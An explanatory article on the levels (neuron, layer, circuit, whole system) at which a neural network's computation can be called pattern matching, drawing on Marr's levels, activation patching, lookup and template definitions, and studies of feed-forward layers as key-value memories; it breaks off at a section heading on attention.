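# At what level of description a neural network's computation counts as pattern matching

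## Background: the parts of a neural network and the levels at which it can be described

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses many simple, connected units to turn one list of numbers into another. Developers choose how the units are connected, then run a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs are right, so nobody has to write the rules of the task into the program. Such networks recognise faces, play chess and write text, but critics have long said that they "merely match patterns". The phrase can refer to a single unit, a group of units or the whole program, and people who argue about it often have different levels in mind.

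Imagine a mathematician and an engineer who disagree about whether the model that OpenAI used on open mathematical problems in 2026 just matches patterns. The mathematician judges the model by its answers. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and in October it published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of those problems as fully solved, and that 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Only 21% were counterexamples, which a search might find by luck; most were general arguments. The mathematician argues that a system that can do this does mathematics and does not just match patterns.

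The engineer looks at the machinery and sees a long sequence of multiplications and additions with no mathematical idea in it. Nesterov (2026), a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, describes a chess-playing network similarly in *Can AI truly prove anything?* The program applies a long sequence of matrix multiplications to a coded position, and "no human can look at these matrices and explain" the insight that beats a grandmaster. Nesterov writes that such programs embody algorithms nobody can understand, and he does not conclude that the insight is missing.

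The engineer and the mathematician may both have their facts right. They contradict each other only if a true description of the multiplications rules out a true description of the proofs.

Actual disputes also draw on arguments that don't depend on what a neuron does. In March 2025 the computational linguist Emily Bender, who with her coauthors established the term "stochastic parrot", debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that the models learn only from the form of words, so their output mainly tests how closely they model their training data. Bubeck held that one can judge understanding only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it can go.

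### Neurons, layers and attention

A neuron in one of these programs is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes a list of input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of *f* leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. For the input (3, 1), the sum is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the output is 4. For the input (1, 3), the sum is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the output is 0. The sum of products, without the bias, is the *dot product* of the weights and the input, written w·x. Among inputs of the same overall size, the dot product is largest for the one with the same proportions as the weights.

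A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel on the same list of inputs, or *vector*, and output a new vector. Stacking the neurons' weights as the rows of a matrix W gives the formula for the whole layer, y = f(Wx + b), which includes a matrix multiplication. Without the non-linear function f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

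Networks that handle text also need a way to move information between words, and most of them use *attention*. The network keeps one vector for each position in the text. An attention head, which is one unit of this machinery, computes three new vectors from each position's vector: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including i. It rescales these scores and turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, an operation called softmax. It then returns the average of the values, weighted by those shares:

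output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the shares aᵢⱼ come from the scores qᵢ·kⱼ

If the query at the word "it" scores highly against the key at "dog", the head copies information about the dog to the position of "it". The weights that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed after training, but how much the head copies from each position changes with the text. A *transformer*, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates attention with layers of neurons. Both add their output to the running vector at each position instead of replacing it.

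### Next-token training

A language model is a network that takes text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Training begins with ordinary text. The network computes probabilities for the next token, and the training program calculates a penalty, or *loss*, of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. A procedure called gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. After this first stage, they usually train current models further on people's ratings of the models' answers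 and on tasks whose results a program can check.

The loss depends only on the network's output. Two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one has stored the phrase and the other has worked out the answer. So if we know that a model learned by predicting text, we know what its developers optimised, but not how the model computes its predictions.

### Circuits and activation patching

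A circuit is a subset of a network's connected components, for example a few attention heads and some neurons in later layers, that together carry out one identifiable task. Circuits are not marked in the code, so researchers have to establish which components do the task. Correlation is not enough, because a neuron may be active whenever a text mentions France without influencing what the model writes about France. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) compares this problem to one in neuroscience, where recordings show which brain cells are active during a task, but only an intervention, such as switching cells on with light, shows what they cause.

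The equivalent intervention on a network is *activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves its internal activity, meaning the numbers that its components output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites the activity at one chosen place with the saved numbers, and lets the computation continue. If the model now answers "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark the sentence names, and later components use it. The researcher can trace a route through the network by repeating this at other places.

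Patching between these two sentences cannot show how the model handles what they share, such as the request for a city, because that stays the same when activity is copied from one run to the other. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, since another component may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

### Two senses of "level"

Neuron, layer, circuit and entire system are *levels of composition*, ordered from part to whole. In an essay on levels, the philosopher Carl Craver notes that, except in special cases, the behaviour of a whole does not depend on its parts taken singly. For example, a grain of sand contributes to the mass of a pile but does not determine it.

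The other sense comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) held that there are three ways one must understand any machine that processes information, and he explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The register can be described by what problem it solves and why it solves that one. It adds, because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and then returning it should leave the customer with as much money as before. Marr says that these conditions, which don't refer to digits or wheels, define addition. (As axioms, they are slightly too weak to do so, since arithmetic on a clock face also satisfies them.)

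One can also ask what procedure the register uses to add. Answering requires choosing a notation for numbers and then an algorithm that works on numbers in that notation. A register typically uses decimal digits, starts from the right and carries when a column exceeds 9. The notation affects which tasks are easy. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of 2 in binary, while multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals.

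Finally, one can ask how the procedure is physically implemented. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also gives the example of a machine built of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm.

These are *levels of analysis*. Marr called them "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware makes some algorithms more practical than others, but an answer at one level leaves many options open at the next. He thought brain science had spent too long on the physical level. To study perception through neurons alone, Marr wrote, is "like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", which make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. In the dialogue that closes the book, he objects in the same way to explaining the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm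 of signal processing, by the transistors of the computer that runs it.

Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. They start by treating the training objective as the problem being solved, because it is the one thing about these systems that people wrote down themselves. This implies that a system optimised to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in a task where commonness is irrelevant. When researchers asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

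Ku and colleagues look to cognitive psychology for ways to study the procedure, since psychologists infer hidden processes from patterns of error. Models that take images as well as text sometimes attach the colour of one object to the shape of another, as people do when they must take in several objects at once. These errors become more common as the objects share more features, which suggests that the model processes the objects in parallel. The physical form in this scheme is the network's neurons, weights and circuits, and activation patching belongs to this level.

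The word "physical" applies only loosely here, because a neuron in a language model is some numbers in a computer's memory that a chip multiplies and adds, not a physical object. McClamrock (1991) allowed for such cases in *Marr's Three Levels*. McClamrock wrote that the basic steps of one algorithm may run on other software, and that the number of software layers between a task and the hardware is a matter of fact about each system.

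### How the two senses cross

The kind of question asked about a network is distinct from the size of the part being studied. The two are easy to conflate, with neurons matched to questions about physical implementation and the whole system to questions about the problem being solved. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) comes close to doing this. It gives a helpful set of three claims about grammar: that a model can complete sentences correctly, that it does so by locating the subject and matching the verb to its number, and that a certain set of neurons encodes that number. But it also describes the level of the problem as the study of the system "as a whole", which ties a kind of question to a size of object.

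Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, hold that Marr's levels are levels of analysis, not levels of organisation. Craver agrees under the heading *Size levels*, where he treats the three accounts as different descriptions of the same system. The cash register example fits this view, since the whole register adds, carries digits and consists of transistors. The feathers example fits less well, because moving from feathers to aerodynamics means moving from a part to a whole as well as from physical form to the problem of staying in the air.

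McClamrock thinks the confusion is in Marr's scheme itself, which treats two changes as one: breaking an activity into smaller pieces, and ceasing to describe the pieces by their role in the whole. He uses computer code to show that one change can happen without the other. The same number in a program may be a command at one point and a piece of data at another. A programmer who relabels each number by its role changes the kind of description without changing the size of the pieces. McClamrock proposes letting a system have as many levels of organisation as it turns out to have, and asking all three of Marr's kinds of question at each level.

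Applying the levels of description to the parts of a network gives a grid. Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and one of its neurons responds to plural subjects.

| | What problem does it solve? | By what procedure? | In what form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Signal that the subject is plural | Weighted sum, then a cut-off at zero | One row of a weight matrix |
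| A circuit | Give the verb the number of its subject | Find the subject, read its number, pass it to the verb's position | A few attention heads and neurons, with their connections |
| The whole model | Predict the next token | Update the vectors layer by layer, then turn the last one into probabilities | Billions of weights in the memory of many chips |

The problem a neuron solves depends on the components around it. McClamrock gives the example of a carburettor's air valve, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Similarly, a neuron with the same weights would signal something else if different components fed it.

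### The question

"Pattern matching" has several meanings, among them comparison with a stored template and retrieval of a stored answer. The claim that a network matches patterns is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the meaning and the level of description. The remaining questions are whether the description is true and, if so, whether it rules out other descriptions of the same network, such as "it adds" or "it proves theorems".

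The engineer in the opening example has a good case that each neuron compares its input with stored weights, but has so far given no reason why a system of such neurons could not also prove theorems. The mathematician has only the network's answers, and different procedures can produce the same answers. A cash register that looked up every sum in a table would print the same receipts as one that added the digits and carried. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change something inside the system and check whether the effects are the ones we would expect from the proposed procedure. They call this kind of match between a network and a procedure causal abstraction.

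## What "pattern matching" can mean

People use "pattern matching" for at least four processes: comparing an input with a stored template, looking up a stored answer, responding to the particulars of a problem as well as its form, and substituting one fragment for another that has behaved the same way before. A network can do one of these without doing the others, and showing that it does each one requires a different kind of evidence.

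### Template matching

A process matches templates if it scores how closely an input resembles a stored pattern and uses the input in no other way. If the stored pattern is a vector w and the input is x, the output has the form g(s(w, x)), where s is the score and g is any function. The dot product w·x is a common score.

A program could read handwritten digits by storing an average image of each digit from 0 to 9, scoring a new image against all ten, and reporting the digit with the best score. You can predict its mistakes from the ten images. If someone writes a 7 far to one side, it may overlap more with the stored 1 than with the stored 7, in which case the program will misread it.

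A researcher can test a whole system for template matching by checking whether resemblance to a fixed set of patterns predicts its answers. A single neuron that computes f(w·x + b) needs no such test, because it matches the input x against a template, the weights w, whatever it has learned. The dot product is an imperfect measure of resemblance, though, because doubling every number in the input doubles the score without making the input any more like the template.

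### Lookup

A process looks up an answer if it stores a list of inputs paired with answers and returns the answer paired with the current input. It does no further computation, and it returns no answer for an input that isn't on the list.

The entries are also independent, so changing the entry for 6 × 7 leaves every other product unchanged, whereas damage to a procedure for carrying digits would cause errors in many sums at once. A researcher who knows what is on the list can test for missing entries by asking the system questions, but must change something inside the system to test for independence.

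Memorisation is a way of learning, and lookup is a way of producing answers. A printed times table allows lookup, although it doesn't learn. A student who memorises the steps of long division still has to compute each quotient instead of looking it up.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, prove that a lookup table can in principle replace any language model that reads a limited number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same text. The table has a rule for each possible text of that length, pairing it with the model's output. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, it would need 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Because such a table exists mathematically for every model of this kind, its existence doesn't show whether a particular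 network stores its answers as separate entries.

### Content-sensitive response to cues

The phrase also belongs to a theory of human thought. In *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* (1990; first published 1987), Margolis argued that thinking consists of recognising patterns and that this process is not in itself logical. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) quotes the book's description of cognition as "built out of sequences of patterned responses to cues".

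The basic step in Margolis's theory is "jumping", or arriving at an interpretation after processing only some of the cues. Massaro's review of *Patterns, Thinking, and Cognition* illustrates it with a puzzle picture in which the viewer has to find a hidden man. Margolis arranged cognition as a ladder. The bottom rung is simple feedback, as in a moth whose eye neurons drive its wings towards a light. The next rungs are pattern recognition, learning, choice and judgment, then reasoning, which is judgment plus language, and finally calculation, which includes logic and mathematics. On this view, no rung needs a radically new kind of machinery, so a person who follows a rule is still recognising patterns.

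Margolis used the theory to explain why people make consistent errors. In one well-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Margolis thought people take "likely" to mean "believable" and give a reasonable answer to a question the experimenter did not ask. Margolis suggested a rewording that should make the error disappear but, as Massaro notes, gave no results for it. Margolis explained another puzzle, in which people choose cards to test a rule, by finding real-life situations that would justify each possible choice. Massaro found these interpretations convincing but objected that a theory that can justify any choice does not predict which cards people will choose.

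Studdiford and Lupyan avoid this objection by saying in advance what should change the answer. A process is content-sensitive if its result depends on which particular things a problem mentions, not only on its form. Suppose Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali. The answer is the same if the problem mentions a painting instead of Chicago, but a painting suggests a room, where people rarely think in compass directions, so a content-sensitive reasoner may do worse on that version. Studdiford and Lupyan gave problems like these to people and to 46 language models.

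They apply the same idea to single attention heads by activation patching. They first replace a head's activity with its activity on a version of the problem that mentions a mountain instead of a painting, and then with its activity on a version that has "south" instead of "north". If changing the object affects the model's answer more than changing the direction does, the head counts as content-sensitive.

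Sensitivity to content is a flaw only when the content doesn't affect the answer, so someone first has to decide which details are irrelevant. For example, a reasoner predicting whether a dropped glass will break would be wrong to ignore the type of floor, because glass is more likely to break on tile than on carpet.

Pattern matching can also be very useful. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a text with nonsense, but kept the word order, small words such as "the" and endings such as "-ed". They asked language models to translate the result into English. "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own, but a model given a whole paragraph of similar nonsense translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

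Another text was a Reddit post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned the nonsense version into a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", the model produced a question about Dutch smoked beef that was close to the original in nearly every other respect. These are selected examples, but the post was only days old, so the model cannot have seen it in training.

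Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas call the process constraint satisfaction, in which each cue narrows down what the others can mean. They distinguish it from lookup, because no database has an entry for "ghanc zawk", and from the algorithm in a calculator, which is "blind to the values being added".

### Substituting fragments that have behaved alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching by what a learner can infer from its training data. Suppose that a fare depends on the passenger, the vehicle and the time of day, and that a learner has seen three fares:

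| Passenger | Vehicle | Time | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| child | train | peak | 3 |
| adult | bus | peak | 3 |
| child | train | off-peak | 2 |

At peak time, "child, train" and "adult, bus" cost the same. A learner who treats them as interchangeable can swap one for the other in the last row and predict that an adult on an off-peak bus pays 2.

The general definition concerns a function f that takes a sequence of fixed length and returns one token. Let D be the set of inputs whose outputs the learner has seen, and choose some of the positions in the sequence, but not all. Two fragments that fit those positions are *functionally k-equivalent* if:

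1. D contains at least k pairs of inputs that differ only in having one fragment or the other at those positions.
2. In every such pair, f gives the same output for both inputs.

Two possible inputs, seen or unseen, are linked if they differ only by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The *k-coverage* of D consists of the inputs in D and every input connected to them by a chain of links. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation within this set.

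In the example, the adult on the off-peak bus is inside the 1-coverage. An adult on an off-peak train is outside it, even though the learner has seen all three words. No two rows differ only in the passenger or only in the vehicle, so the learner has no evidence that it can swap either one alone. It also can't swap "peak" and "off-peak", because the child's train fare changes between them. With k = 2, the adult on the off-peak bus is outside the coverage too, since the two fragments share only one context.

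The learner can still predict the wrong output for an input inside the coverage. If the adult's off-peak bus fare is 4, the swap gives the wrong answer. Once the learner sees that fare, the fragments no longer meet the second condition.

To test how networks generalise in this way, Chang and colleagues built tasks that allowed no other way to generalise. In the simplest, the output is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are tables filled in at random. Each example gives the three inputs and the final output, but not the intermediate value b = f₁(x₁, x₂). They set aside 30% of each table and trained a 96-million-parameter transformer from scratch on examples that used only the other 70%. They then tested it on 2,000 questions that combined table entries from training in new ways, and on another set of questions that each needed at least one entry absent from training.

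With 50 possible tokens, the network's accuracy on questions that needed new entries stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, because nobody can work out a random entry without seeing it. The new combinations are a more informative test. All of them were already inside the 1-coverage with 5,000 training examples, yet even with 10,000 examples and 50,000 passes through the data, accuracy on them depended on the strength of the evidence. The network learned a combination sooner and more reliably if it remained covered at higher values of k.

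The researchers also looked inside the network and found that it had learned to represent pairs (x₁, x₂) with the same b by similar vectors. They used interventions to show that its answers depended on these vectors. So the network was matching patterns by this definition, and it was also computing an intermediate value it had never been shown.

Chang and colleagues then proved that, with n possible tokens, about nᶜ examples are enough for a learner of this kind to answer all the new combinations, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. For k of 2 or more, some tasks also require that many. The exponent is 2.25 for k = 2 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured exponent was no lower for larger networks. It was 2.13 with 68 million parameters, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as many examples.

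The definition also predicts a failure when x₂ feeds into both f₁ and f₂ directly, because two pairs with the same b are then interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. Networks trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations did not reach full accuracy under the usual training, and a 1.5-billion-parameter network did no better. After 36,000 passes, one network reached 96%, but it had formed a separate representation for each combination of b and x₂ and none for b alone. Training networks to write down b before the answer helped but did not solve the problem.

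These results come from small, artificial tasks, where the researchers knew every training example and could compute the coverage. The same calculation is impractical for a large language model, which learns from trillions of tokens in texts of many lengths. The claim that a chatbot generalises only by substitution is meaningful, but it is very hard to check without that calculation.

### Heuristics, algorithms, variables and world models

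A heuristic responds to one feature of the input and favours some answers. For 36 + 47, one heuristic might favour answers near 80 because both numbers are near 40, and another might favour answers ending in 3 because the last digits are 6 and 7. Together they favour 83. Each heuristic has to detect its feature, which may involve template matching, but neither stores the answer.

An algorithm has defined intermediate steps and gives the right answer for every input in its domain. A complete table of one-digit sums is always right, but it is not an algorithm in this sense because it has no intermediate steps. A collection of heuristics may have many steps and still fail on some inputs.

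Variable binding means holding a value in a general role, so that the same operation applies to any value. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model is shown "the program was translated by a compiler" rewritten as "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", it then writes "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The pattern "x was V by y" has slots, and each can take a new phrase. The same task can also use random symbols, so that knowledge of dogs or compilers doesn't help.

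Many people would call filling in such a template a clear case of pattern matching. Chang and colleagues classify variable binding as a mechanism beyond pattern matching, because a slot can take a phrase the learner has never seen there. Two researchers could therefore agree on how a model does this task and still disagree about whether it is matching patterns.

A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of things and processes in the world and guides behaviour. Studdiford and Lupyan list role-filler independence among its expected properties, so "north of" should work the same way whether it relates a city or a painting to Ali. A content-sensitive response conflicts with this property, although a system can have components of both kinds. Template matching by neurons is compatible with it, since those neurons could be the parts of a world model.

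### Hard cases

A ten-by-ten times table is pure lookup. It has 100 entries and no answer for 12 × 13. But someone who multiplies 47 by 6 on paper follows an algorithm, and some of its steps may be lookups. For example, they might look up 7 × 6 = 42 and 4 × 6 = 24, shift the 24 one place to get 240, and add the 42 to reach 282.

Substitution does not help in learning the multiplication table. If a and b are different positive numbers, a × c never equals b × c, so no two numbers are interchangeable. If each number is a single token, the coverage of any set of products is just that set. A learner who has seen only 7 × 8 and correctly answers 8 × 7 may have used the fact that the order of the factors does not matter. Chang and colleagues treat using this fact as a separate mechanism, because it relies on a property of multiplication as a whole.

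Programmers also use "pattern matching" for searching text with a regular expression, a short formula that describes a set of strings. For example, (ab)* describes any number of repetitions of "ab", so it matches "ababab" but not "ababa". None of the four senses fits this use. No list could hold the infinitely many matching strings, and a string that nearly matches is still rejected. The search program also doesn't learn from examples or solve problems whose form could be separated from their content. It runs an algorithm that reads one letter at a time, keeps track of which letter should come next, and correctly classifies strings of any length.

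Production systems are a stronger example of pattern matching. A production system is a list of rules that each pair a condition with an action. When the symbols in the system's workspace meet a rule's condition, the system performs that rule's action. In a string-rewriting system, the workspace is a string of symbols and the actions change it. The logician Emil Post studied such systems in the 1940s.

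One variety, called a Lag system, compares the start of the string with its rules, adds the output of the matching rule to the end, and deletes the first symbol. Here is what happens to "aaa" if the only rule is a → bb:

aaa → aabb → abbbb → bbbbbb

The system stops there because no rule applies to b. It has turned three a's into six b's, and it will double any other number in the same way. It only matches, adds and deletes symbols, but in doing so it follows an algorithm for doubling.

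With enough rules, such a system can compute anything that any computer can. The standard way to prove this is to show that the system can imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run every possible program by reading and writing symbols on a tape. Schuurmans and colleagues converted a small universal machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. Each rule looks at two neighbouring symbols and adds one or two symbols to the end. The system can read only at the front, so it reaches other places by repeatedly moving symbols from the front to the back. This is so slow that a single move along the tape can take about n³ steps for a string of n symbols.

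They then put the rules into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, and checked that it applied all 2,027 correctly. An outer loop passes the model two symbols at a time and adds its reply to the string. In each call, the model only has to find the right rule in a list, but the whole process can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

Schuurmans and colleagues show that if every rule adds exactly one symbol, so that the string never gets longer, the system can no longer compute everything computable. If the string can grow, even a language model that is only a table of four-symbol sequences can do so. All of these systems work by matching, so the difference in what they can compute comes from their memory.

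Several theories of human cognition describe the mind as a production system, a classic form of symbolic artificial intelligence. Smolensky and colleagues connect these systems to transformers. They designed a programming language made of productions, which are rules that pair a condition with an action. They proved that the language can express every computable function and wrote a compiler that turns its programs into the weights of a modified transformer. When a query matches a key in this network, a rule's condition is met, and the value vector carries out the rule's action. Because a compiler sets the weights, the work shows what a transformer of this type can compute but doesn't show what ordinary training produces.

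Attention in such a network follows a symbolic rule by comparing vectors, so saying that the network matches patterns doesn't show that it fails to follow symbolic rules. The two descriptions conflict only if "matches patterns" means that irrelevant content affects the result, which is how Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas contrast it with a calculator.

### The four senses at each level

In the table below, a claim is trivially true if it holds for every network of the standard design, whatever the network has learned. It is empirical if we have to examine the particular network to know whether it holds. It makes no sense if the definition of pattern matching requires something that the part of the network being described does not have.

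| | Neuron | Layer | Circuit | Entire system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching | Trivially true | Trivially true: one template per neuron | Empirical: does resemblance to stored patterns settle the result? | Empirical: does resemblance to stored patterns predict the answers? |
| Lookup | Makes no sense: one set of weights is not a list of entries | Empirical: can one entry change without affecting the others? | Empirical: can one entry change without affecting the others? | Trivially true that some table would give the same answers; empirical whether the network stores one |
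| Content-sensitive response | Empirical, once someone has separated the form of the task from its content | Empirical, on the same condition | Empirical, on the same condition | Empirical: do irrelevant changes of content alter the answers? |
| Substitution within coverage | Makes no sense: a neuron has no training questions and answers of its own | Makes no sense, for the same reason | Makes no sense as a claim about coverage; empirical whether the circuit represents interchangeable fragments alike | Empirical, but testable only if the training data are known |

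## Single neurons and layers

### Why every neuron matches a template

Every neuron matches a template because of what a dot product measures. For any weights w and input x,

w·x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. To see why, write the squared distance between w and x in two ways. Multiplying it out gives |w|² + |x|² − 2(w·x), and the law of cosines gives |w|² + |x|² − 2|w||x| cos θ. The two expressions are equal, so their last terms are equal too.

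The cosine is 1 if the input has the same proportions as the weights, 0 if the vectors are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The bias b sets a threshold. If the neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, it is active only when |w||x| cos θ is greater than −b.

Take a neuron with weights (3, 4), which have length 5, and a bias of −30:

| Input | Length | Cosine | Dot product | Output |
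|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| (8, 6) | 10 | 0.96 | 48 | 18 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.6 | 30 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| (0, 20) | 20 | 0.8 | 80 | 50 |

Among the three inputs of length 10, a better match gives a larger output. The input (3, 4) matches the weights perfectly but is too short to reach the threshold. The largest output comes from (0, 20), a mediocre match, because it is so long. Transformers limit the effect of length by rescaling the vector at each position before it enters a layer.

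Most current language models use a *gated* neuron, which has two sets of weights. It takes the dot product of its input with each set, passes one result (the gate) through a non-linear function, and multiplies that by the other result. If the gate is 3 and the other result is 2, the output is close to 6. If the gate is −3 instead, the output is close to 0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active gated neuron responds selectively to one direction. For positive outputs this direction is the sum of the two sets of weights, and for negative outputs it depends on their difference. So a gated neuron also compares its input with fixed patterns.

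Neurons match templates regardless of what the network has learned. They do so in a chess program, in the model that OpenAI used to prove theorems, and in a network with random weights. Template matching by neurons therefore cannot be used to distinguish a network that reasons from one that doesn't.

### Two neurons that detect equality

A pair of neurons can do something that neither could do alone. Let x and y now be single numbers, and let two neurons receive both of them:

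a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(y − x)

The first neuron has the template (1, −1) and the second has the template (−1, 1). If x is larger, a is the difference and b is zero. If y is larger, b is the difference and a is zero. Their sum is therefore the distance between the two numbers, which is zero exactly when x equals y. For whole numbers, a third neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b) turns this into a yes-or-no answer:

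| x, y | a | b | ReLU(1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 8, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,003, 1,000,003 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single neuron can't separate equal pairs of inputs from unequal ones, whatever its weights. The point (½, ½) is halfway between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the neuron's weighted sum at (½, ½) is the average of its sums at the other two points. If the sums for both unequal pairs fall on the same side of the neuron's threshold, the sum for the equal pair does too.

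These neurons store no numbers to compare with, whereas a lookup table would need a separate entry for every number. Their output depends only on whether x and y are equal, not on their values, so they are not content-sensitive. With two neurons for each coordinate, a layer can compare two whole vectors this way, including vectors for words that never appeared in training. The group therefore runs a small algorithm with defined intermediate steps, while each neuron in it matches a template.

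This example shows that template matchers can be combined into something that is not a template matcher. Its weights are set by hand, however, so finding out whether a trained network contains such a combination requires examining that network.

### Feed-forward layers as keys and values

The layers of neurons in a transformer, called *feed-forward layers*, hold about two-thirds of its weights, not counting those that convert between tokens and vectors. In 2020, when most research on transformers was about attention, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of what these layers do. Each neuron has incoming weights, which they call its *key*, and outgoing weights, which they call its *value*. Leaving out the biases, the layer computes

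FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of neuron i. The calculation has three steps:

1. The layer takes the vector x at the current position, which by then contains information about the preceding text.
2. It takes the dot product of x with every key and applies f, which gives a coefficient for each neuron.
3. It multiplies each value by its neuron's coefficient and adds up the results. The network then adds this sum to the running vector.

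At the end of the network, the model compares the running vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary to get the probability that each token comes next. A value can therefore raise the probability of particular tokens. In Geva and colleagues' illustration, one key detects text that describes a period of time and ends with "a", and its value raises the probability of "while".

To find out what real keys detect, they studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, picking ten neurons at random from each layer out of 65,536 in total. For each neuron, they computed the coefficient for every prefix of every sentence in the training data and collected the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern "shallow" if it involved wording, such as a repeated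 phrase, and "semantic" if it involved topic.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were shallow; the strongest fragments for one neuron in layer 1 all ended with the word "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to text about television shows that shared no obvious wording. As a further check, the researchers deleted single words from the fragments for 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last word made less difference in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons depend less on exact wording.

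The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues compared the token that each value promoted most with the word that came next in the neuron's strongest fragment. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the two still differed for most neurons. The account works well in the clearest cases, such as a neuron in layer 15 that promotes "each". Of its 50 strongest fragments, 68% continued with "each", as in "when bees and wasps resemble each other".

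The same experiments are evidence against reading "memory" as lookup. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and the layer added their values together. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token for any of its neurons. So hundreds of entries contribute to each answer instead of one, and changing one value would affect every input that activates its neuron. Very common continuations may be an exception. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, the next word was a common one such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store such patterns.

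Researchers still use this vocabulary. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which studies neurons that help with sums, describes a key as measuring "how well the input matches its learned pattern". *MemoryLLM* (2026) extends the account to gated neurons by treating the gate as strengthening or weakening each key. But the annotation study covered only the strongest responses of 160 neurons in one small model, and one person judged each neuron. It shows that people can find patterns among the inputs that activate a neuron most, but not what the neuron contributes on other inputs.

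### Attention as matching

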